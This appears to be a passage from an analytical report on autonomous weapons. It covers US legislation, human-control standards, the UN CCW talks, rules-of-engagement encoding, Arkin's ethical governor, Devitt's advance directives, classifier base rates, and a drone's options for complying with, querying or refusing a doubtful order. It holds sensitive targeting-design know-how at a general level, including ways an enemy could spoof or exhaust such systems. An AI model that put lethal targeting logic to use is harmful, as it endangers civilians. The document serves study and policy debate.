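Senior review would become a legal requirement, with criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association points out that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. That could leave too few testers to meet the requirement.

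The draft's only absolute ban is on using autonomy or AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed this in 2023. The ban does not cover choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had tried to prohibit in a separate bill. A person would still make the final decision, possibly from a list of targets that software drew up.

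The committee still urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so it is not hostile to autonomous weapons. The committee's text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial portions from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the text into the main draft, so the framework had support from both parties at that stage.

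Negotiators from the two chambers then worked out a common bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released its text on 8 December. Both chambers still had to pass the text and the president had to sign it before it became law. The Senate's framework is for now a proposal with no binding force, and it is unclear whether it survived the negotiations. The parts on procurement and research in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include narrower provisions, such as standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. No heading in those two parts matches the framework's general rules on human judgment, its incident repository or its nuclear ban, but the bill has many other parts that could well contain such rules.

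### Three standards and one drone

*Appropriate levels of human judgment* is one of three current standards. Its American supporters value its flexibility and rely on testing, training and senior review to prevent its abuse.

The ICRC, many governments and most campaigners prefer the phrase *meaningful human control*. It means that people must keep real control over each use of force, so a general decision to send a machine into battle is not enough. In the ICRC's version, users can exercise much of that control before launch by setting limits on the mission. On a stricter reading, a person must also be able to stop the attack until the last moment.

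Hepworth and colleagues proposed *meaningful human command* as an alternative to both. They start from the military distinction between command and control. In their model, people decide a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk. The machine acts within those decisions and may use some initiative when it cannot reach anyone.

In many cases the three standards lead to the same answer, but they differ when a drone loses contact with its operator. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone on a two-hour mission to destroy enemy rocket launchers of one model within an area ten kilometres by ten. According to the latest intelligence, civilians have left the area. After fifty minutes, jamming cuts the drone's link to its operator. Ten minutes later, its software identifies a launcher.

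Under the US directive, this drone is an autonomous weapon system, because a model of launcher is a type of target, not a specific group that an operator has selected. It needed senior review because it is hunting rather than defending anything. The directive does not require a constant link. The launcher is inside the square and the two hours have not run out, so the drone may fire if the officials approved it for use without supervision. If they approved it only as an operator-supervised weapon, it must hold fire, because commanders must use a weapon as approved and nobody can now intervene.

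Under the strict view of meaningful human control, the drone should hold fire in either case. The ICRC's approach gives a less certain answer. A rocket launcher is military by nature, the area is supposed to be empty and the mission is short, so the commander may have controlled this strike well enough in advance. But the intelligence is an hour old, and nobody can check whether families have started to return.

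Under meaningful human command, the answer depends on the orders. If the commander foresaw the jamming and told the drone to continue, the strike carries out a human decision. If the orders did not cover a loss of contact, the drone would have to infer what the commander would have wanted, as the evacuation vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story did when its message did not get through.

Small changes to the facts produce further differences:

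| What the drone finds after losing contact | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher inside the square, with nobody near | Hold fire on the strict view; on the ICRC's, possibly fire | Fire if the approval covers use without a link | Fire if the orders cover loss of contact |
| A launcher beside a farmhouse with people in the yard | Hold fire | Hold fire, unless the commander weighed such harm beforehand | Hold fire, unless the commander lawfully accepted that risk |
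| A launcher that has driven 300 metres outside the square | Hold fire | Break off, since no operator can extend the area | Break off if the boundary was a firm limit; perhaps pursue if it was only guidance |

In the farmhouse case, the legal duties of attack mostly determine how much human judgment is needed, and all three standards depend on whether the drone can detect the people.

The launcher outside the square is the most revealing case. Commanders draw boundaries for different reasons. A line may protect a village or a neighbouring unit, or it may only be a guess at where the enemy will be. A good lieutenant often knows which, and mission command rewards officers who act on that knowledge. The evacuation vehicle's detour was an example of the same kind of initiative, but it could have been reversed, unlike a missile launch. For an armed machine out of contact, the American rule is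 more prudent on this point. A supporter of human command could reach the same result by treating every boundary as firm unless the orders state otherwise.

The American standard has a different weakness. In the simplest case, its answer depends on an approval that the public never sees, and two sets of officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone without either breaking the rule. The strict form of human control avoids this but has a military disadvantage, because an enemy who jammed the drones in the area could stop all of them from attacking, including those aimed at launchers that are firing on a town.

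### The UN talks

Diplomats have tried to combine the terms "judgment" and "control" in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. Drafts from its expert group have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" is the American term, and "control" comes from supporters of a new treaty. "Context-appropriate" leaves open how much of either a given attack needs, so governments could agree on the text and still disagree about the drone in the previous example.

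Many of the same governments favour a two-tier treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or under adequate human control, and regulate the rest. The dispute is over what to ban. The ICRC would include all autonomous weapons aimed at people. A 2022 Chinese working paper drew the line much more narrowly, describing "unacceptable" weapons by a set of features, including that they cannot be stopped once started. Few armies would want such a weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

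The conference meant to settle the next step met in Geneva in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the main positions. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It also cited its own earlier paper, in which it insisted on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the majority that wanted a binding protocol, arguing that governments had not written existing law with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

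The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so a majority of any size is not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the bargaining almost hour by hour. Løvold clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but much of what happened can be seen in the sequence of drafts. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. On Friday a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared, but hardly anyone seemed to know what that would be.

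The supporters of a treaty kept making concessions into the night. In place of a protocol, they accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

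The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The change of verb matters because a mandate to negotiate would have committed states to bargaining over an agreed text. With "prohibitions and restrictions" removed, the mandate no longer guarantees the two-tier structure, though the group may still propose it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of talks. According to JURIST, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call to preserve meaningful human control. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

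The Swiss view is partly right, because the group will at least be drafting something. But any single state can still block the result in 2028, and the two that resisted most in November have given no sign of changing their positions. For now, a commander who wants to use an autonomous weapon must follow the existing law of war and their own government's requirements, and the conference has added no new duty.

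### An officer's case for human decisions on the ground

The diplomats argue mostly about categories of weapon. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) starts from an order that Ramos himself gave. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and they were twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. The Rangers had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken casualties, and smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting along the ridge.

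Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

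Ramos argues that people must keep making decisions about the use of force in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little clutter and sensors can tell one object from another fairly easily. A street in a ruined city is different, because a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or about to shoot. Soldiers read behaviour and social cues to work out what such people intend, whereas AI, in his view, calculates probabilities from patterns and does not judge. He rejects the idea, which he associates with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that more data and computing power will close this gap.

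One objection is that humans made the error on the ridge. Ramos's platoon had experienced soldiers, air support, radios and the human judgment he defends, and it still shot its own side. A system that tracked every Ranger's position might have stopped the attack. Ramos partly concedes this when he writes that AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

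The episode is weak evidence for either side. Everything Ramos heard pointed to the enemy, so his mistake seems to have come from bad information rather than poor judgment. A machine with the same reports might have fired too, and sooner. One mistaken order also does not show how often platoon leaders get such decisions right. Ramos's claim that AI is structurally incapable of judgment covers future systems as well as present ones, and a firefight in 2009 cannot settle it. To settle it, someone would have to compare how people, machines and the two together handle the same confused scenes, including scenes that an enemy had arranged to deceive them.

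The story better supports the arrangement Ramos actually recommends, in which a machine informs the decision and a person makes it. The machine would have given a platoon leader misled by his own men's reports a second source with different weaknesses, and a warning that friendly troops might be at the target could have made him wait. A warning only helps if it comes in time and the leader takes it seriously, which tired people under fire may not do.

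His distinction between the open sea and the ruined street is also more useful than a single rule for all weapons. It resembles the American exemptions, which allow supervised machines to defend ships and bases against incoming equipment. On a ground patrol, the same approach would require a person to decide on each target, because mistakes are more likely there and the people in view may be civilians or friendly troops.

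## Turning rules of engagement into limits a machine can follow

Someone has to write the limits on force in a form the machine can use, whether a person approves every target or only sets those limits before launch. Armed forces already have rules of engagement, but they developed them for people. A pilot who reads "hostile intent" on a card can draw on training, experience and a sense of how other pilots behave. Software has only what its developers gave it, so they must decide which rules to turn into yes-or-no checks and what to do about the rest.

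### What the rules contain

States usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so the best public guides are handbooks for drafting them. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a menu from which any country can assemble its own set, and the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* has a similar purpose. The Sanremo menu is divided into numbered series, each covering one activity, such as self-defence, identifying targets or crossing borders. The drafter picks an option that prohibits, restricts or permits the activity, then fills in blanks marked "SPECIFY". For example, one option prohibits approaching within a specified distance of a specified area. Much of this would be familiar to a programmer, because the menu is already a form with parameters.

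The current US standing rules date from June 2005. Much of the document is secret, but the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a US Army guide for military lawyers, explains the public part. Like the Sanremo menu, it separates force used in self-defence from force used to accomplish a mission. A US unit commander always has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit, and limits on the mission do not reduce either. Three terms determine when American forces may shoot:

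- A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated. It includes force used directly to impede the forces' mission.
- *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force of that kind. According to the handbook, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".
- A *declared hostile force* is one that a competent authority has named as hostile. Units may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness.

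On 19 August 1981, two Libyan Su-22 aircraft fired at US Navy F-14 fighters, which then shot them down, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Libyan shot was a hostile act. If the American crews had fired first because of how the Su-22s were approaching, they would have had to rely on hostile intent, which is much harder to judge. If their government had declared the Libyan air force hostile, they would only have had to confirm that the aircraft belonged to it.

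The two handbooks differ on what commanders may do when the rules don't mention something. In the Sanremo handbook, Cole and colleagues tell commanders to assume that they have no authority beyond self-defence. American commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, unless an added measure restricts it. The exceptions are powers reserved to the president, the defense secretary or a combatant commander, who must grant them expressly. An officer can work with either default by asking questions or using common sense. In software, the default decides every case that the drafters forgot, so the Sanremo approach is much safer for a machine, even one in American service.

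The Sanremo menu also has reserved powers, called retained rules. A retained rule has no effect until a named commander activates it, for a single case or for a set time, area or mission.

Its rules on identification were worded for people and can be hard to apply to a machine. One option requires visual identification, which includes looking through binoculars or a periscope. Another lets the drafter require several means from a list that includes thermal imaging, electro-optical sensors (such as cameras), intercepted signals, a track's origin and behaviour, and "identification friend or foe", a coded radio exchange. Because the list separates electro-optical sensors from visual means, a drone that sees only through a camera may be unable to satisfy the visual rule. A commander who gives it that rule has either forbidden it to fire or left its programmers to reinterpret the order.

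### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence forces also use weapons-control orders, which a commander can change by radio in seconds. In US and NATO usage there are three:

- *Weapons hold*: fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- *Weapons tight*: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

Software can store the order as a setting with three values, and the most important difference between them is how unknown aircraft are treated. An airliner with a broken transponder is safe under weapons tight unless someone mistakes it for an enemy, but under weapons free it is safe only if someone recognises it. Weapons free does not suspend the law of war or the other rules of engagement, and a trained crew knows that it must still verify that a target is military. A machine needs a separate check for this because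 the wording of the order does not include it.

### A card for an uncrewed escort

Soldiers and aircrew usually see only a short summary of the rules, often on a pocket card. The card below is invented. During a war between two states, an armed uncrewed jet escorts a crewed tanker over the sea, and an officer in a nearby radar aircraft commands the mission. Written for a human pilot, the escort's card might read:

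1. Protect the tanker from air attack.
2. From 0600 to 1000, you may attack enemy combat aircraft and armed drones inside the patrol area.
3. Identify each target by at least two independent means.
4. Weapons are tight. Only the mission commander may change this.
5. Use air-to-air missiles only, and no more than two per target.
6. Get the mission commander's approval before attacking a crewed aircraft.
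7. You may always use force against an aircraft that attacks the tanker or shows hostile intent towards it. Warn it first if time allows.
8. Do not fire if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

The same card as conditions looks like this:

| Rule | Condition for firing | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area and time | Escort, target and predicted point of impact are all inside the boundary; the clock reads between 0600 and 1000 | Navigation system and radar |
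| Target type | The track matches an enemy combat aircraft or armed drone and no protected type | Classifier and intelligence data |
| Identification | At least two listed means agree, and they do not share a sensor | Sensors and data links |
| Weapons order | The setting is "tight" and the track is positively hostile, or the setting is "free" and the track is not friendly | Authenticated message from the mission commander |
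| Weapon | An air-to-air missile is selected; fewer than two already fired at this target | The aircraft's own records |
| Approval | The target is uncrewed, or an unexpired approval names this track | Mission commander |
| Hostile act | The track has launched a weapon towards the tanker | Sensors |
| Hostile intent | No adequate condition | A person |
| Excessive harm | No adequate condition; as a stricter substitute, no civil aircraft within 20 kilometres of the missile's path and no wreckage over land | A person sets the substitute |

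Even the easy conditions have to be interpreted. "Inside the patrol area" could refer to the escort, the target at launch, or the place where the missile hits, which may be many kilometres further on. The table requires all three to be inside the area. A looser rule would allow more shots, but a missile could cross a border.

The conditions also need an order of priority. Suppose a crewed enemy fighter launches a missile at the tanker at 1005. The permission to attack enemy aircraft has expired, and the mission commander has not approved this target. The seventh rule still allows the escort to fire, because mission limits do not restrict self-defence. A pilot would know this from training, but a program that required every condition in the table to be met would prevent the escort from firing.

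The card does not allow the escort to defend itself. Cole and colleagues list the rules for protecting a force's property separately from those for defending its people, so a commander can decide whether saving the aircraft alone justifies firing a missile and risking a wider fight. The case for firing is much stronger if losing the escort would expose the tanker's crew, and the card should cover that situation explicitly.

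### What the conditions leave out

In their handbook, Cole and colleagues base hostile intent on capability and intention. Sensors can establish much of an aircraft's capability. The handbook lists several possible signs of intention: aiming weapons, flying an attack profile, coming within weapon range, illuminating a target with radar, passing on targeting information and ignoring warnings. Software can detect most of these, but Cole and colleagues caution, with good reason, that no checklist can settle the question conclusively.

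The same behaviour can be innocent or hostile. A pilot who ignores a radio warning may be attacking or may have a broken radio. One who flies straight at the tanker may be defecting, and the only clue could be an intelligence report from that morning. The US definition therefore calls for assessing all the facts and circumstances known at the time, which nobody can list in advance. An enemy who learned the escort's list of hostile signs could also avoid them until the last moment, or imitate them with cheap drones to make the escort waste its missiles.

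The handbook suggests that forces unsure of another aircraft's intentions might test them by changing course to see whether it follows, or by illuminating it with fire-control radar. But radar illumination is also on the list of hostile signs. If both sides flew uncrewed aircraft with the same simple code, each could treat the other's test as a threat.

Allies do not always agree on the terms either. Some countries treat hostile act and hostile intent as part of the mission rules rather than self-defence, and some allow higher authorities to limit a unit's right to defend itself. An escort protecting another country's tanker would need instructions on whose definition to use.

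"Excessive" harm is also hard to code because the law of war gives no formula for it. A commander can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a stricter rule. Cole and colleagues suggest, for example, prohibiting any attack with foreseeable collateral damage, or any attack expected to kill or injure more than a specified number of people. Software can apply such a limit if it can estimate the harm. The card's 20-kilometre rule works this way, but it will block some lawful shots. The handbook says that such restrictions should generally apply to missions and not to self-defence, so the question of what counts as excessive still has to be answered when someone attacks the tanker.

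The Sanremo targeting checklist is a flowchart that resembles a computer program, with ten questions that lead either to "do not attack" or to a permitted attack that someone must keep monitoring. Three of the questions can be answered mostly from stored records: whether the attacker has authority, whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list, and whether the orders allow collateral damage. Most of the others require an estimate or a judgment, such as whether destroying the target would offer a definite military advantage. The flowchart makes these questions harder to forget, but somebody still has to answer them.

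### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed software to enforce coded limits on lethal force. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe bounds. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and works in these steps:

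1. The aircraft's main controller proposes to use lethal force, and the governor intercepts the command.
2. An evidence module turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the engagement zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. The governor retrieves the active constraints. Those from the law of war are in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Those from the mission's rules of engagement are in short-term memory.
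4. It checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
5. It checks the obligations, which are constraints that require force in a given situation, and blocks the attack unless at least one applies.
6. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination whose expected damage is acceptable given the target's military importance. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
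7. If the attack passes, the command goes through. If not, the governor reports which constraint was responsible so that the operator or planning software can try something else.

Let F be the active prohibitions, O the active obligations, D the expected damage and L(n) the damage allowed for a target of military importance n, from 1 to 5. The governor permits an attack only if every prohibition in F is false, at least one obligation in O is true, and D ≤ L(n). In the prototype, a target of importance 1 justified no collateral damage, and only a target of importance 5 justified a high level. The designers described these values as purely hypothetical.

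In one simulation of the governor, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its engagement zone. The controller proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another simulation, which Arkin, Wagner and colleagues still use in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although people in the taxi might die.

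The program considers the most effective weapon first and stops at the first one whose damage falls within the limit. The aircraft also carried four smaller missiles. In the simulation's invented figures, each missile was far less likely to destroy the convoy, but it endangered civilians within 20 feet instead of 2,000. The program did not calculate whether several missiles could have destroyed the convoy and spared the taxi. Given the duty to minimise civilian harm, the order of the search matters as much as the list of prohibitions. A programmer could easily change that order once someone had noticed the problem.

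The governor would handle most of the table well for the escort. If the controller proposed a launch while an airliner was 15 kilometres from the missile's path, the evidence module would record the airliner and the governor would block the shot. It would do this on every mission, however long the escort had been flying. It could also show the mission commander the reason, which is useful if the tanker is in danger and the commander has another way to protect it.

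The governor's obligations fit the card less well, because the Sanremo rules permit and prohibit force but seldom order anyone to shoot. A pilot who may fire can still wait, for instance if the other aircraft seems about to turn away. In the governor, permission alone is not enough for the machine to fire, so the card's "may attack" has to become something like "must attack enemy drones that approach the tanker". When the obligations are narrow, this makes the machine more restrained, since it never fires merely because nothing forbids it. But broad obligations remove the discretion that the original rule gave the pilot, so the designers would do better to add a category for permitted force and let a person decide whether to use it.

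The governor also checks only lethal actions. Rules of engagement cover much more, including how close to fly to another force, whether to enter an area and where to point sensors. An escort could follow its firing rules and still provoke a fight by crossing a border or turning its radar on a neutral patrol. Sending movement and sensor commands through the same kind of check would be a relatively easy way to close this gap.

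A harder problem is that the governor relies entirely on the statements it receives. If the evidence module records a hospital as a barracks, every later step can work correctly and still lead to an unlawful attack. The designers acknowledged this, calling accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their research. They attached a measure of certainty to each identification, set a minimum for each mission, and let the aircraft look for better evidence when the certainty was too low. This helps when the measured certainty is low, but does much less when a decoy has made it wrongly high.

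The design also lets operators override constraints. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, examined the consequences of such overrides and built a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that an override would send a message to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Overrides are useful when a constraint is wrong, as when an outdated map shows a school on an empty site, but they also mean that the governor restrains the machine more firmly than it restrains the people in charge.

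Arkin told Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design. In later work for the US military research agency DARPA, Arkin and colleagues encode the law of war and rules of engagement as a network of claims and evidence, which they use to score a weapon's readiness for a particular mission. A military might well want both this score and a system that blocks individual shots during the mission.

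### Permissions recorded beforehand

The governor enforces limits but does not settle who should decide the difficult cases, or when. S. Kate Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed that commanders decide as many as they can before the mission, in a document called an *advance control directive*. Hepworth and colleagues credit her with introducing the term "meaningful human command", but their version relies on a commander's intent, while hers relies on well-bounded permissions.

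Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander faces a similar problem when a machine will act too fast to follow, or so slowly that nobody can stay alert. The commander may have only seconds to decide once a missile approaches the tanker, but could have spent days considering the decision beforehand.

The process starts with a team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They run the mission in simulation at a pace people can follow. They slow down fast events, such as an interception, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol. At each decision they work out what the machine should do and what would trigger it. The commander then approves a directive that covers, among other things:

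- what the machine can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and other conditions the directive assumes
- the missions and actions it authorises
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander has authorised
- the records the machine must keep.

During the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the situations in the directive and carries out the matching instructions. It records its actions and sends the record once communications return. The planners use the record to improve the next directive.

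For the escort, this partly solves the problem of hostile intent. The team might simulate an attack by armed drones while jamming cuts the radio link. The commander could then record that the escort may fire if the link is down, at least two means identify a track as an enemy armed drone, and the track is within 40 kilometres of the tanker and closing. The software does not have to work out what the drone's operator intends, because the commander has already judged that such behaviour is threatening enough on this mission. For crewed aircraft, where a mistake could kill a defector or a lost pilot, the commander might permit only a response to an actual launch.

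Devitt argues that a directive is valid only if commanders decide freely, understand the consequences and can do the reasoning involved. If they were given only part of the relevant information, perhaps because a supplier showed them only the successful simulations, they cannot properly take responsibility for the result. She also wants directives to cover failures to act, for example when an uncrewed vessel could help a stranded boat nearby but would reveal its position by doing so.

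The main objection is that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter in medicine, and Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence for this. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss the possibilities in enough depth beforehand. She warns militaries to take this seriously, but replies that engineers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind about the agreement.

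The first half of that reply is stronger than the second. Intercepting drones over open water involves fewer possibilities than the last months of a person's life, so a directive for that task could be reasonably complete. But a patient's directive often fails because circumstances have changed, and an escort's directive can fail for the same reason even if the machine follows it exactly. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

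The analogy is also weak because patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders impose them on other people. Devitt responds that commanders also take a risk, because they become morally and legally responsible and may suffer lasting distress if the machine causes harm. That gives them a reason to be careful, but the people they endanger still haven't consented. The comparison therefore supports planning ahead more than the use of force, and Devitt does not claim otherwise. She argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification and let others examine it.

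Another danger is that signing becomes routine. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work, after which a military would build up a library of directives to reuse and update. A tired commander might sign a copied directive that still contains last month's assumptions about civilian air traffic. One safeguard would be to write such assumptions into the directive as conditions, so that the escort's permission lapses if, for example, it detects more civil aircraft than the number stated in the directive.

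Directives and governors work best together. A directive can supply the permissions and limits for a particular mission, and a governor can enforce them. Combining them doesn't settle what the machine should do in a situation that neither covers, though Devitt's machine would at least stay within its authorised actions.

### How much an alert proves

Both designs depend on the machine correctly identifying what it detects. Suppose the escort's radar tracks 1,000 aircraft over several weeks, 10 of them hostile, and its classifier flags 95 per cent of the hostile aircraft and 5 per cent of the others. An alert would be only about 16 per cent likely to be right, rather than the 95 per cent a commander might assume, because the classifier would flag about 50 aircraft that aren't hostile and only 9 or 10 that are.

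On average, the classifier will flag 9.5 of the 10 hostile aircraft. It will also flag 5 per cent of the other 990, which is 49.5. Of about 59 alerts, then, only 16 per cent are right. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of aircraft that are hostile, s is the proportion of those that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of the others that it wrongly flags. When hostile aircraft are rare, even a small f produces more false alerts than true ones. Reducing f has a large effect, as does adding a second check or facing a different mix of aircraft:

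| Situation, per 1,000 aircraft | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile, 5% of others wrongly flagged | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10 hostile, 0.1% of others wrongly flagged | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 10 hostile, 5% wrongly flagged, then a second independent check of equal quality | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| 500 hostile, 5% of others wrongly flagged | 475 | 25 | 95% |

Only 16 per cent of the aircraft the classifier flagged would be hostile. An alert alone therefore falls far short of the positive identification that weapons tight requires, and should never authorise a shot. Alerts are still useful for deciding where to look. One could prompt the escort to move closer, send a radio query or ask the mission commander to check the track.

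The card requires two means of identification because the second check raises the share of correct alerts to 78 per cent, although the escort now misses about one hostile aircraft in ten. The gain depends on the checks making different mistakes. Devitt warns that a creative enemy could plant false information across several types of data at once, and a decoy that fooled both the radar and the camera would remove most of the benefit.

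With 91 per cent of its alerts correct, the classifier could reasonably count as one of the card's two means, arguably the main one. But roughly one alert in eleven is wrong. If the wrongly flagged object is likely to be a weather balloon or an unarmed enemy drone, a commander might accept that error rate and let the escort fire at uncrewed targets by itself. If it could be an airliner, the error rate is far too high, and the card should keep requiring the mission commander's approval.

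The final row shows that the right permission can change even when the software doesn't. The same classifier that was wrong most of the time on a quiet patrol is right 95 per cent of the time in a mass attack. A commander might loosen the escort's limits during the attack, but should tighten them again when it ends, because the next unknown aircraft is much more likely to be harmless.

The classifier's own confidence score is a poor substitute for this calculation. Devitt points out that when a model reports 95 per cent confidence that an object is an enemy truck, the number measures how well the object fits the model, which may differ from the real world in fog or when someone has set out cardboard wheels. A rule such as "fire if confidence exceeds 95 per cent" is easy to code, but the threshold is meaningful only if someone has measured how often the classifier is wrong in similar conditions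 and can reasonably estimate how many of the nearby aircraft are hostile.

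## Deciding when the machine should refuse, ask or stop

Commanders set a machine's limits in advance, but the machine will eventually receive an order that conflicts with what its sensors detect, or one that nobody should have given. Military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and refuse clearly criminal ones, but there is much less agreement about what a machine should do.

### When a soldier must refuse

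In the United States, Articles 90 and 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice make it a crime to disobey a lawful order. In wartime, wilfully disobeying a superior officer can carry the death penalty. The Manual for Courts-Martial, which implements the code, allows courts to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so soldiers who disobey do so at their own risk. The inference does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime.

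International courts usually consider the duty to refuse orders when a defendant claims to have followed them. The 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal allowed superior orders to reduce a punishment but not to excuse the crime. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient about war crimes. It excuses subordinates who were legally bound to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, provided the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law states that every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

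Two cases show how clearly unlawful an order must be before a soldier has to refuse it. In 1958 an Israeli military court convicted border policemen who, under orders, had shot nearly fifty villagers at Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew the villagers had not heard about. The court compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying over it. American military courts ask whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley, who killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in 1968, failed that test, although he said his captain had ordered the killings.

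Many doubtful orders are less clearly unlawful than these. A soldier who obeys one will usually have a defence if it turns out to be unlawful, but a soldier who refuses is safe only if a military judge later agrees that the order was unlawful.

The threshold for refusing an order is high because subordinates usually know less than their commanders. A sergeant told to shell an apparently empty farm may not know about a command post in the cellar. If soldiers debated every such order, their units would act more slowly and lose people. It would also be unfair to punish soldiers for missing something an ordinary person could not have recognised under fire.

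These reasons do not all apply equally to machines. A drone cannot be imprisoned, so fairness to the subordinate no longer matters. A drone may have less information than its commander about the campaign but more about the target, because its camera is closer. A software mistake can also affect more places than one squad's mistake, because a thousand aircraft running the same software can all repeat it.

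### Six responses to a doubtful order

Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to destroy a warehouse where the enemy stores rockets. As the drone approaches, its camera detects people carrying stretchers through the door. If the warehouse has become a medical post, the attack may be unlawful. If the enemy is moving rockets on stretchers, it is probably lawful. The designers could have given the drone any of six responses:

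| Response | Benefit | Cost if it is the wrong choice | If the radio link is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Fast and predictable | Patients die in a medical post the commander did not know about | The attack goes ahead on old information |
| Comply and record | As above, with evidence for investigators | The same deaths, though easier to explain | The record stays on board and may be lost with the drone |
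| Ask for confirmation | The commander learns about the stretchers before the drone fires | The rockets may leave, or hit someone, during the delay | No answer comes, so the drone needs a default |
| Pass the decision up | Someone who did not give the order checks it | A longer delay, and headquarters may know less about the fight | As with asking, unless another link reaches headquarters |
| Decline | No attack, and the drone can continue with other tasks | A lawful target survives and its rockets may kill people | It still works, but nobody can correct a mistake |
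| Stop and return | People can inspect a drone that may be faulty or hacked | The whole mission is lost, including any protection it gave to troops | It still works, but an enemy can send drones home by jamming them |

The right response depends partly on whether the error is likely to be in the commander's information or intentions. Asking is enough if the commander hasn't heard about the stretchers, but one who knows about them and wants to kill the patients will confirm the order. Passing the decision to a superior is useful in that case, although officers will stop trusting a machine that does this too readily. Recording doesn't directly protect the patients in either case, but it may deter a commander who expects an investigation.

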